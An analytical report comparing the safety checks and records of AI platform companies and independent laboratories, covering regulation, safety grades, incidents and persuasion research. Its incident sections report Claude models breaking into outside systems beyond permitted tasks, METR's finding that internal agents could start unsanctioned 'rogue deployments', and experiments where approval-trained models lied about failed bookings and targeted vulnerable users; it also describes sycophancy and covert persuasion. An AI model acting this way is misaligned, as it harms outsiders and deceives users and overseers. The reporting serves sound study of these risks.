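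Fines can also be much larger for a platform, because the maximum depends on the entire company's revenue. GDPR fines can reach 4% of worldwide annual revenue, and DMA fines can reach 10%. A company with $200 billion in annual revenue, including $2 billion from AI, could be fined up to $8 billion for a serious privacy violation in its AI business, four times that business's revenue. Regulators usually fine companies far less than the maximum. In April 2025, for example, the Commission fined Meta €200 million under the DMA.

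The DMA's gatekeeper duties barely affect independent laboratories. The act covers an AI assistant built into a gatekeeper's service, but ICLE points out that it may not cover a separate app such as ChatGPT. The rules thus depend on how a company reached its users, so OpenAI could have a larger audience than a designated platform's assistant without having any of the special duties.

Platforms also have legal obligations arising from past privacy scandals. In a 2019 settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission, Facebook paid $5 billion and agreed to review the privacy risks of every new or changed product before launch. Zuckerberg must personally certify that the company complies, and an independent assessor monitors its privacy programme. Google accepted 20 years of privacy audits in 2011. AI laboratories are younger and have had less time to come under such orders.

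The Facebook order is unusual because it requires a review before a product launches. But the reviewers look for privacy risks, so they could approve an AI model that leaked no personal data even if it was very good at attacking power stations.

Courts have also begun to hold platforms responsible for what they show people. In 2026, the Regional Court of Munich issued a temporary injunction against Google because its AI Overviews had falsely associated two publishers with scams. According to Techdirt, the court treated the summaries as Google's own statements rather than as links to what others had written. The same reasoning could apply to an independent laboratory's chatbot, which also writes its own answers.

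A platform company also faces legal risk from the rest of its business. A Frankfurt court held Meta liable for scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram (Stan, 2026, *German court rules Meta liable for scam ads on Facebook and Instagram*). The judges decided that, because of its algorithms, Meta could not use the defence that EU law gives to companies that merely host other people's material. Losing such a case may make a company more careful about giving an AI agent access to its advertising system.

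Platforms also have more reputation to lose, but it isn't clear that this makes them cautious. In February 2023, an advertisement for Google's AI chatbot Bard showed it making a factual error about a space telescope, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Investors may have been punishing carelessness, but they may equally have feared that Google was falling behind ChatGPT, which would have given Google a reason to move faster.

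### What triggers the state safety laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws aimed at the most powerful AI models, with nearly the same two thresholds. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it trains, or begins to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. It becomes a "large frontier developer", with many more duties, if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The definitions are in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the California law, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

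None of the definitions depends on how much user data a company holds. They mention data only in defining a foundation model, which must be trained on "a broad data set". It doesn't matter whether the data came from the company's own users or whether rivals could get it. Two companies that have the same revenue and use the same computing power have the same duties, even if one also has the private messages of a billion people.

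Extra data can bring a model under these laws only by increasing the computing power needed to train it. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token. The largest Llama 3 model had 405 billion parameters and about 15 trillion tokens of training text, so it needed roughly 3.6 × 10^25 operations, a little over a third of the threshold. A year of YouTube uploads, at the earlier estimate of 28 trillion tokens, would bring the text to 43 trillion tokens:

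$$6 \times (405 \times 10^{9}) \times (43 \times 10^{12}) \approx 1.04 \times 10^{26}$$

The model would then be just over the threshold. A developer could get the same result with 28 trillion tokens from any other source. Data that a company uses only after training, to ground a model's answers or personalise them, doesn't count toward the threshold.

The $500 million revenue threshold applies to platforms sooner than to start-ups. Because the laws count affiliates' revenue, a search company that trains its first frontier model immediately becomes a large frontier developer, even if it has never sold an AI product. A start-up that has raised $3 billion but has sales of $100 million does not, because investment isn't revenue. The New York law originally covered developers based on their computing costs, according to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), and that test might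 well have included such a start-up. In March 2026 the governor signed amendments to bring the law into line with California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic earn far more than $500 million, so the difference matters mainly for newer laboratories.

Large frontier developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. When they release a model, they must also summarise their risk assessments. They must report serious incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in the other two states. From 2028, Illinois will require a yearly audit by an outside firm with no financial interest in the developer. But no state official has to approve a model before release, and a developer may publish its risk summary on launch day.

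New York and Illinois also require large frontier developers to disclose their owners, but the rule is looser for publicly traded companies. They have to name only owners with a stake of at least 50%, while private companies have to name everyone with at least 5%. A publicly traded company might not have to name a founder who holds most of the votes but a seventh of the shares, depending on how officials interpret the word "interest".

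The fines are small for a large platform company. New York and Illinois can each fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Alphabet's revenue in 2024 was $350 billion, or about $1 million every 90 seconds.

All three laws define a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have helped someone make a weapon of mass destruction, committed a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evaded control. A company's use of private messages to manipulate voters would normally fall outside this definition.

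Legislators could change the triggers. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update them, considering how simple they are and whether outsiders can verify them. A trigger based on user data would do badly by both criteria, because outsiders can't easily measure how much data a company holds or how useful it is. A separate California law, mentioned in CalMatters' *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, already makes developers publish information about the data they train on, but not about data they merely hold.

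More companies will probably reach the computing threshold soon. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed it now, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

### The checks side by side

Fewer outsiders can refuse platform companies in advance, but more authorities can punish them afterwards. The threat of punishment can make a company more careful about privacy violations and false statements, which courts see often. But it is a poor substitute for a refusal when the danger is a model that escapes human control, because a fine would come too late.

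| Check | Platform companies | Independent laboratories | Who faces the stronger check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' consent | Can train on years of public posts after changing their terms | Can train on chats after changing their terms, but have no archive of posts | Laboratories, though the gap is small for chats |
| Publishers' refusal | Google's search division could use pages that publishers had withheld from AI training | Publishers can block the crawler and keep their Google traffic | Laboratories, compared with Google |
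| Need for money | Profits from advertising, software or shopping can cover AI losses | Investors and cloud companies can set conditions, but may push for speed | Laboratories |
| Control of the company | Founders can outvote other shareholders at Meta and Alphabet, but not at Microsoft or Amazon | OpenAI's nonprofit and Anthropic's trust have formal powers, which may fail under pressure | Laboratories, on paper |
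| Release | Can add AI to apps that people already use | Have to attract users or get access to someone else's platform | Laboratories |
| Privacy law and past settlements | Hold more personal data, risk larger fines, and in Meta's case must review products before launch | Must follow the same privacy law, with less data and fewer old orders | Platforms |
| Gatekeeper duties | Must open some features to rivals and limit how they combine data | Mostly exempt, even with a very large audience | Platforms |
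| Liability and reputation | A mistake in AI can damage a much larger business | Courts may hold them responsible for chatbot answers too | Platforms |
| State frontier safety laws | Revenue from any business counts towards the $500 million | New laboratories can avoid the heavier duties until their sales grow | Platforms at first, then no difference |

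## How the safety records of platform companies and other developers compare

If platform companies face weaker checks, and those checks affect safety, they should have worse safety records than independent laboratories. Outsiders have graded the companies' safety practices, and both kinds of company have now had enough incidents to compare.

### Grades from a panel of experts

The best-known rating is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, whose newest edition (July 2026) covers nine companies. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, including tests for dangerous capabilities, protection for whistleblowers and responses to serious incidents. Seven outside experts then graded each company in each area, choosing how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades,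 counting an F as 0, a C as 2 and an A as 4.

| Company | Type | Overall grade and score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Laboratory | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | Laboratory that became a platform | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | Platform | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | B- |
| Meta | Platform | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | D+ |
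| Z.ai | Laboratory | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | Platform | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | D |
| xAI (now SpacexAI) | Platform | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | D |
| DeepSeek | Laboratory | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | D- |
| Mistral | Laboratory | F (0.33) | F | F | F | D- |

Nobody has measured how much user data each company holds, but the scores can be grouped by type of company. The platform companies Google, Meta, Alibaba and xAI average 1.21, and the five laboratories average 1.32, only slightly higher. Which group looks safer depends on how OpenAI is classified, since it is now a platform too. Moving it from the laboratories to the platforms raises the platforms' average to 1.43 and lowers the laboratories' to 1.09.

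The critics' case is stronger if the comparison includes only American companies, since Anthropic and OpenAI both rank above Google, Meta and xAI. But a random ranking of the five would put those two on top one time in ten. The index also leaves out Microsoft, Amazon, Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu, so more than half of the large platform companies have no grade.

### Three very different platform companies

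Google, Meta and xAI each own a large service with a lot of user data, but Google's score is three times xAI's. The reviewers gave Google the same grade for risk assessment as Anthropic and OpenAI. They credited it with extending its safety framework to cover manipulation and the use of AI inside the company. They also complained that outsiders can't tell which internal body, if any, could stop a release over executives' objections.

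Meta has published a safety framework and pays outsiders who find certain serious flaws in its models. But the reviewers said Meta had enforced a non-disparagement agreement and suppressed dissent in other ways, which makes its whistleblowing policy less credible. They found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. The company had written down thresholds for dangerous capabilities but had no procedure linking them to release decisions.

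User data can't easily explain these differences, and neither can founder control, which Google and Meta have in common. Between the December 2025 and July 2026 editions of the ranking, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh, though both companies held large amounts of user data throughout. Managers' decisions are a more likely cause.

OpenAI's grade fell from a C+ to a C over the same months, while its audience grew. This is only weak evidence for the pattern a critic of platform companies might expect, because the grade is an average of seven people's opinions and it moved by one step.

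### How far the grades reward openness

Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing. A simple average of the grades in the other five areas gives almost the same ranking, with only Z.ai and Alibaba changing places. But reviewers also need published information to grade those areas, so a company that tests its models carefully and publishes nothing may look the same as one that doesn't test.

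The institute sent each company a survey, and the five that returned it (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai) also took the first five places. Companies that care about safety may be more willing to answer, or answering may have earned them credit that the others missed. Either way, answering the survey predicts a company's rank far better than owning a platform does. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns against treating the scores as certificates of how safely individual models behave in use.

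Wealth and experience may matter too. Interviewed for *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026), the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, wondered whether the top three do well because they are American or because they are rich and have worked on AI the longest, but he declined to guess. Anthropic and OpenAI also began with safety as part of their stated purpose, so their grades might reflect the people they attracted more than their lack of a search engine or social network.

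All of the top four have weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous. Sabina Nong, who led the institute's evidence-gathering, told Krishan that Anthropic would now consider some pauses only if its competitors also paused, and that Google DeepMind and Meta had dropped their pledges. OpenAI attached conditions like Anthropic's. The two laboratories, Anthropic and OpenAI, therefore compare slightly better, but a promise that depends on every rival's agreement may never take effect.

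### A rating that tests the models themselves

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) launched a different kind of rating on December 1. It measures how reliably a model refuses harmful requests while still answering harmless ones on the same subjects, and it doesn't take companies' policies into account. The rating combines four public tests with one of the firm's own, which checks whether common tricks can get around a model's refusals.

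A model that refused everything would be useless, so the score counts both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, with more weight on the first. If refusing harmful requests counted twice as much, a model that refuses 99% of them but answers only 60% of harmless requests would score 86. One that refuses 90% and answers 98% would score about 93, even though it helps with ten times as many harmful requests. The ranking depends partly on how much weight the raters give to needless refusals.

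The firm tests private models through their developers' own services, so any filters around the model can improve its results. It tests downloadable models without such filters, because a criminal could run them that way. This puts developers that publish their models at a disadvantage, whether or not they own a platform.

A high score would not show that a platform company uses its data safely. The first version leaves out manipulation, flattery and privacy, the areas where personal data could do the most harm. It also leaves out sexual images made without the subject's consent, and it measures refusals rather than what an agent does during a long task. Several of the worst recent incidents involved behaviours it omits.

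### Safety reports that arrived late

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, Google and other companies promised to be open about how they handled serious risks. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, and soon made it free to use. It did not publish a model card, a document describing a model's tests and limitations, until April 16, and defended the delay by calling the model experimental. Critics said the first version of the card lacked detail.

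The voluntary promise failed as a check on Google, which could decide for itself when a release was real enough to need documents. User data had nothing to do with the delay, but Google's existing audience meant more people could try the model in the meantime.

OpenAI had done nearly the same thing a few weeks earlier. It launched deep research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, on February 2, 2025, and published the safety report 23 days later, on February 25. Google took 22 days. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a separate safety report, saying it was not a frontier model.

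### Chatbots and vulnerable people

In August 2025 Reuters reported on more than 200 pages of internal rules for Meta's chatbots. The rules allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children and some false medical information. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules. Meta confirmed the document was genuine, said the passages about children were mistakes, and removed them after Reuters asked about them.

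Meta's internal reviewers approved chatbot rules that most parents would have rejected at once, and the company changed them only after journalists reported on them. Meta didn't need user data to write bad rules, but its apps put the chatbots in front of teenagers who were already using the apps for other reasons.

That same month, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thinking and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. Families have since brought more cases against OpenAI and also against Google, according to the Future of Life Institute.

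User data may have contributed to the OpenAI case, because training on people's ratings can make a model too agreeable, as happened with a GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. Meta's staff approved conversations that they should have forbidden, while OpenAI's safeguards failed when someone used the product for months. Meta's failure reflects worse on its leaders' judgement, but the harm alleged against OpenAI is more serious than a bad written rule.

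### Images of real people and attacks on real computers

At the end of December 2025, people on X began asking Grok to undress women in photographs that others had posted. Grok often complied and posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including roughly 23,000 that appeared to show children. xAI first limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, and later blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing.

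Both the model's filters and the decision to release the feature had failed. Of all the incidents at platform companies, this one depended most on what users had posted, because harassers edited those photographs, whether or not xAI had trained a model on them. X also supplied the editing tool and the audience, so a harasser could find, edit and share photographs in one place. A laboratory without a social network could build an equally permissive image tool, but its users would have to find the photographs and share the results elsewhere.

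The independent laboratories have also had serious failures, though nothing quite like this. The Inquirer (2026) reported that in July 2026 OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner.

Anthropic had a similar problem while testing its models' hacking skills. Its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but an outside contractor's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth, from January 2026, only in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, an evaluation organisation. A wider search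 of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

The wrong connection can't explain everything, because the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access in a separate hacking test. The model went beyond the permitted task in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed poor operational security, but also the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task.

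Anthropic told Congress in a letter that its incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals. It later retreated from the letter, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the company could have handled it better. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a critic's list of the company's failings that includes the letter.

None of these companies has suggested that consumer data caused the break-ins. The models were good at hacking, and their testers had not contained them. A mistake in a laboratory can therefore harm outsiders before the company releases anything to the public.

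The July safety grades don't reflect most of this, because the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3. By then the Grok images and Meta's rules were well known, but Anthropic and OpenAI had not yet disclosed their break-ins. The gap between their grades and Google's may narrow in the next edition.

### Weak cryptography as a test case

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had each found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. Cryptography keeps payments, passwords and messages private, and proves who sent a message. The companies said the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. The weaknesses do not affect newer US standards designed to withstand quantum computers, so organisations can protect themselves by switching to those standards.

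Platform data is an unlikely source of this ability. Search records and holiday photographs contain very little that would help find a flaw in an encryption method. Reinforcement learning on mathematical problems would help much more. The companies haven't explained how their models acquired the skill, and both now have plenty of chats to train on. Still, taking away Google's search logs or Meta's posts probably wouldn't have prevented a discovery like this at either company.

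When the two companies found these dangerous weaknesses, they reported them to the US government, consulted officials about what to disclose, restricted access to the findings and kept their methods secret. They also tightened security around their most capable models and began adding safeguards to stop models from helping with new attacks. Both plan to move their systems to the newer standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

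Anthropic had been more open about less dangerous findings. Its paper *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack on a proposed signature scheme and another on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use, and a careful developer would publish harmless results like these while withholding dangerous ones.

But almost everything known about the December case comes from the companies and the government. The companies say they reported the weaknesses promptly, but they won't give exact dates, so outsiders can't check. The National Security Agency called the discoveries a "significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, but in a joint statement with two other agencies it found no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their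 Models Found Have Always* (2026). Both descriptions could be right if attackers would need months to turn the mathematics into a working attack.

The Rupture Brief also raises the concern that knowledge of where encryption fails is becoming confined to two laboratories and a few officials. Platform critics fear this kind of concentrated power, but here it arose at companies that had started without a platform. A platform company might have been better placed to help, because one that runs a browser and a phone operating system can move billions of people to safer encryption with a software update.

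Competition sceptics also have reason to worry. Two companies found such weaknesses separately, so a third may find them soon and may not tell anyone. If other developers trail in cryptography by about as much as Z.ai's GLM 5.3 does in cybersecurity, they could reach this ability around the time Anthropic and OpenAI finish switching. Many smaller organisations will take longer to switch.

The Future of Life Institute reports that the US Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 within days of its release in June 2026. OpenAI said its own Astra model had reached a "critical" level of ability in cybersecurity, and at first limited the model's strongest functions to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The amount of user data did not determine who had a dangerous model or who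 could restrict it in either case.

### What outside reviewers found at Anthropic

Anthropic has the highest safety grade, so an outside review of its reasoning helps show how far that grade can be trusted. In August 2026, Anthropic published a 186-page report on the risks from its models. It rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models acting on aims their developer did not intend, as "low". Its previous report had rated this risk "very low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the personal security blog rud.is. Anthropic also disclosed that it had failed for eleven months to notice a gap in its automated screening for chemical and biological misuse.

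METR's reviewers agreed in October that the risk from misalignment in Anthropic's models was probably low (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Their main reason was that the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not that Anthropic's safeguards or training would prevent one. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. If the reviewers are right, the models will become more dangerous as they become more capable, unless the safeguards improve too.

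The reviewers also read examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A grade based mostly on published documents would not reflect that weakness, and other companies may have similar problems that nobody outside has seen.

The review had two limits. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed passages, although it did neither. In November, METR published another study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This time, according to METR, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers. Competition therefore gave Anthropic a reason to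 withhold evidence that the public could have used to judge it.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined platform companies and laboratories together. Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they monitored those models. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them hard to shut down.

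That exercise could have produced the best available comparison, because the same people examined two platform companies and two other developers in the same month. But any company could withdraw without the public finding out, and METR tried not to invite comparisons between those that stayed. METR depends on good relations with the companies and acknowledges that this affected its choices. The public therefore can't tell from the report whether Google and Meta control their own AI agents better or worse than Anthropic and OpenAI do.

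## How personal data can itself add to the danger

Most of the failures in the companies' safety records had little to do with user data, but the data can do harm more directly. A company could use what it knows about people to manipulate them, and a government or a thief could obtain the same data.

### What a model gains from knowing its listener

Experiments on persuasion test the most direct version of this worry. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either another person or OpenAI's GPT-4 online for ten minutes. Each participant defended a randomly assigned side of a question such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Some opponents received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition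 on a five-point scale before and after the debate.

GPT-4 was most persuasive when it had the six facts. The odds that participants would agree more with their opponent after the debate were then 81% higher than in debates between two people without such facts. When GPT-4 and a human debater were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was the more persuasive one 64% of the time. Human debaters were no more persuasive with the facts than without them.

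The 81% combines the effect of personal data with the effect of replacing a person with GPT-4. Without the facts, GPT-4 had odds 22% higher than a human's, so the facts raised its odds by about 49% (1.812 ÷ 1.219 ≈ 1.49, using the unrounded figures). This difference was not statistically significant. The original article said it was because of a calculation error, which Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) reported in *Author Correction*. The corrected range runs from a 3% reduction in the odds to a 128% increase, so the facts may have helped a great deal or not at all.

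A much larger project, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), found that using personal information gave language models a small but clear gain in persuasiveness. In it, 76,977 adults in the UK discussed political issues with one of 19 models. The project tested three ways of using personal information. The simplest put the person's starting opinion, and their reasons for it, into the model's instructions. The second trained the model on earlier conversations together with those opinions and nine details such as age and party. In the third, a separate scoring model used the same information to choose the most persuasive of at least a dozen possible replies.

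Without personal information, a conversation moved people's opinions by 8.5 points on a 100-point scale, according to Hackenburg and colleagues. Personal information added 0.43 points, about a twentieth of that, and no method added more than one point. Other changes did much more:

| Change | Extra movement in opinion (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Personal information about the listener | 0.43 |
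| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Using a scoring model to pick the most persuasive reply (open models) | 2.32 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o with different post-training | 3.50 |

A developer doesn't need a platform to make any of the larger changes. The scoring model was trained on about 56,000 conversations with paid participants. With it, a model small enough to run on a laptop became about as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o. The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. For example, the newer GPT-4o made noticeably more false claims than the older one.

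The two projects' results are compatible, because the range in the corrected debate study includes a very small effect. The settings also differed. GPT-4 wrote only a sentence or two at each stage of a debate, so picking the right argument for its opponent may have mattered more. In the longer British conversations, a model could try many arguments and learn about the listener from their replies, even if it started with no personal information.

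Smaller studies have also had mixed results. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) found that messages ChatGPT had matched to people's psychological profiles influenced them more than generic ones. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for messages tailored to the reader. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised charity appeals raised more money than generic ones in one study but not in another, and appeals written for the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones. If inaccurate personal data is worse than none, a platform's more accurate records could help it persuade people.

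None of these experiments gave a model years of someone's searches, posts or messages. Six demographic facts are a poor substitute for knowing that a person recently lost a job or stopped speaking to a brother. The small effects are therefore reassuring about the kind of profile a political campaign could buy, but less reassuring about what Google or Meta could do with their own records.

### Persuasion in ordinary use

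A recent field experiment came somewhat closer to a real assistant. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot that 3,160 people used for about three months. Participants who already used AI brought a "handoff document", in which their usual assistant described their preferences. After four weeks, the chatbot began secretly arguing against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the conversation gave it a natural opening. Other participants used an ordinary version for the whole period and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

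Eight weeks of secret persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and one open conversation moved them by 0.36. If people had been voting on a payment of $1,500 a month, the secret campaign would have shifted about 1% of the votes and the open conversation about 21%. The 1% estimate is uncertain and the true figure could be zero, but 1% of 10 million votes would be 100,000. The effect of the handoff documents is unknown because the researchers did not compare people with and without them.

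The chatbot's main difficulty was finding a chance to bring up basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the people it was supposed to persuade had seen any mention of the subject. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested topics to everyone's home screen, and the figure rose to 60% by the end. A platform company could do the same through a news feed that people already read, and could use its records to identify who was likely to be interested.

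Extra openings alone might not be enough, though. People whose earlier chats offered more openings had over twice as many persuasive conversations as those whose chats offered few, but their opinions changed by no more. Participants who had received the secret persuasion were also slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and slightly less willing to keep using it.

Shopping gives a company many more chances to persuade people, because the customer has come for a recommendation. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, let 2,012 people choose an e-book from a catalogue in which a fifth of the titles were secretly "sponsored". With an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored books highly, 22.4% of people chose one. With a chatbot instructed to promote those books, 61.2% did. Adding a warning and a "Sponsored" label lowered this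 to 55.5%, but the change was not statistically significant. When the chatbot also had instructions to hide the promotion, 40.7% still chose a sponsored book, and few participants could tell which books it had favoured.

Changing someone's choice of a cheap book is easier than changing their politics. The experiment also didn't vary how much the chatbot knew about the shopper beforehand, so it shows that a company can steer customers without old records. Records could still help the company decide when to approach someone, for example by revealing that they have just moved house and need a loan.

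Velez and colleagues suggest that outsiders could catch secret persuasion by regularly sending a chatbot the same questions and watching for more political answers. This would work well for a change that affects everyone, but less well if an assistant used personal data to decide whom to persuade, because an auditor's test account might never receive the biased answers.

### How training on approval can teach a model to mislead

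Personal data can also cause harm when a model is trained on people's reactions to its answers. The score that guides reinforcement learning usually combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct and whether users like it.

Suppose someone asks a model whether to put their savings into a friend's restaurant. With invented numbers, an honest answer scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.6 for approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.95. If approval counts for 20% of the total and accuracy for the rest, the honest answer scores higher, at 0.84 to 0.67. At 60%, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.81 to 0.72. Training favours flattery once approval counts for more than about 46%, even if nobody at the company wants a flattering model.

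OpenAI changed this kind of balance when it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (a model's tendency to flatter people or agree with them too readily). The updated model reinforced users' doubts and anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

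Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the model did well on the company's standard tests, which included no specific check for sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. OpenAI decided to trust the users. Their trial was unlikely to reveal the problem because it measured approval, and putting too much weight on approval had helped cause the problem.

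OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first public explanation. In it, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It has since added tests for sycophancy to its release process.

Five months earlier, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had warned about this kind of training in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained small language models on ratings from users simulated by AI. In one setting, a model tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. Users gave poor ratings when the model admitted this, so it learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. In another setting, a model learned to encourage drug use and violence in users who wanted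 to hear that their impulses were fine.

The researchers then made only 2% of the simulated users vulnerable and had the rest reward good advice. The model learned to recognise the vulnerable users from descriptions of their personalities, and it encouraged harmful behaviour in them while treating most other people properly. Ordinary testing can easily miss this, because an auditor who checks conversations with 50 randomly chosen users has a 36% chance of seeing none from the vulnerable 2%.

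Adding safety examples to the training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, but it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another model to remove bad conversations from the data worked better, but sometimes the trained model learned subtler manipulation instead.

These experiments show that training on approval can lead a model to single out gullible users, but not how often this happens with real people. The researchers created the gullible users and gave the model clues about who they were. OpenAI's account doesn't suggest that GPT-4o singled out vulnerable people. But a model has to recognise vulnerable people to single them out, and an assistant that remembers years of conversations has far more clues than a short description provides.

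### What researchers have found since

Real users seem to reward some harmful answers. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, for exchanges that could distort someone's beliefs or lead them to act against their own values. Some users asked Claude to write entire romantic conversations for them and apparently sent its messages word for word. In other conversations, Claude emphatically endorsed people's elaborate stories of persecution.

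The most common severe problem, a serious risk of distorting someone's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average. A developer that trained on those ratings without correcting for this could make the problem worse. Some people also expressed regret after sending messages that Claude had written, and a rating given straight after the answer would not have captured that regret.

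Information about the user can make a model more sycophantic even without further training. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) reports that several models agreed with users more when given stored profiles of them, but Meta's Llama 4 Scout did not. OpenAI also saw cases in which ChatGPT's memory made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it generally did.

Personalisation had smaller effects in a Google DeepMind experiment, *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026). In it, 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships every day for five days. One version had a memory of earlier conversations, another had a profile from a survey, and a third had no information about the user in advance. People felt closer to the chatbot as the days passed, but no closer to the personalised versions than to the ordinary one. Personalisation also did not make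 them more likely to accept impossible suggestions.

People also revealed more about themselves each day, and this increased fastest with the version that had a memory. Its users revealed an average of about 3.3 personal details per session by the researchers' count, compared with 3.0 for the ordinary version. The difference is small, and the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance. But an assistant that remembers more may gradually collect more, and five days is short compared with the years people may use one.

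### From conversations to adverts

On December 16, 2025, Meta began using people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose which adverts and posts they see. The change included conversations through Meta's smart glasses. Fortune (2025) reported that people could avoid it only by not using the assistant. More than a billion people used the assistant every month, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. This use is separate from training, since Meta can use a conversation to choose an advert without changing a model.

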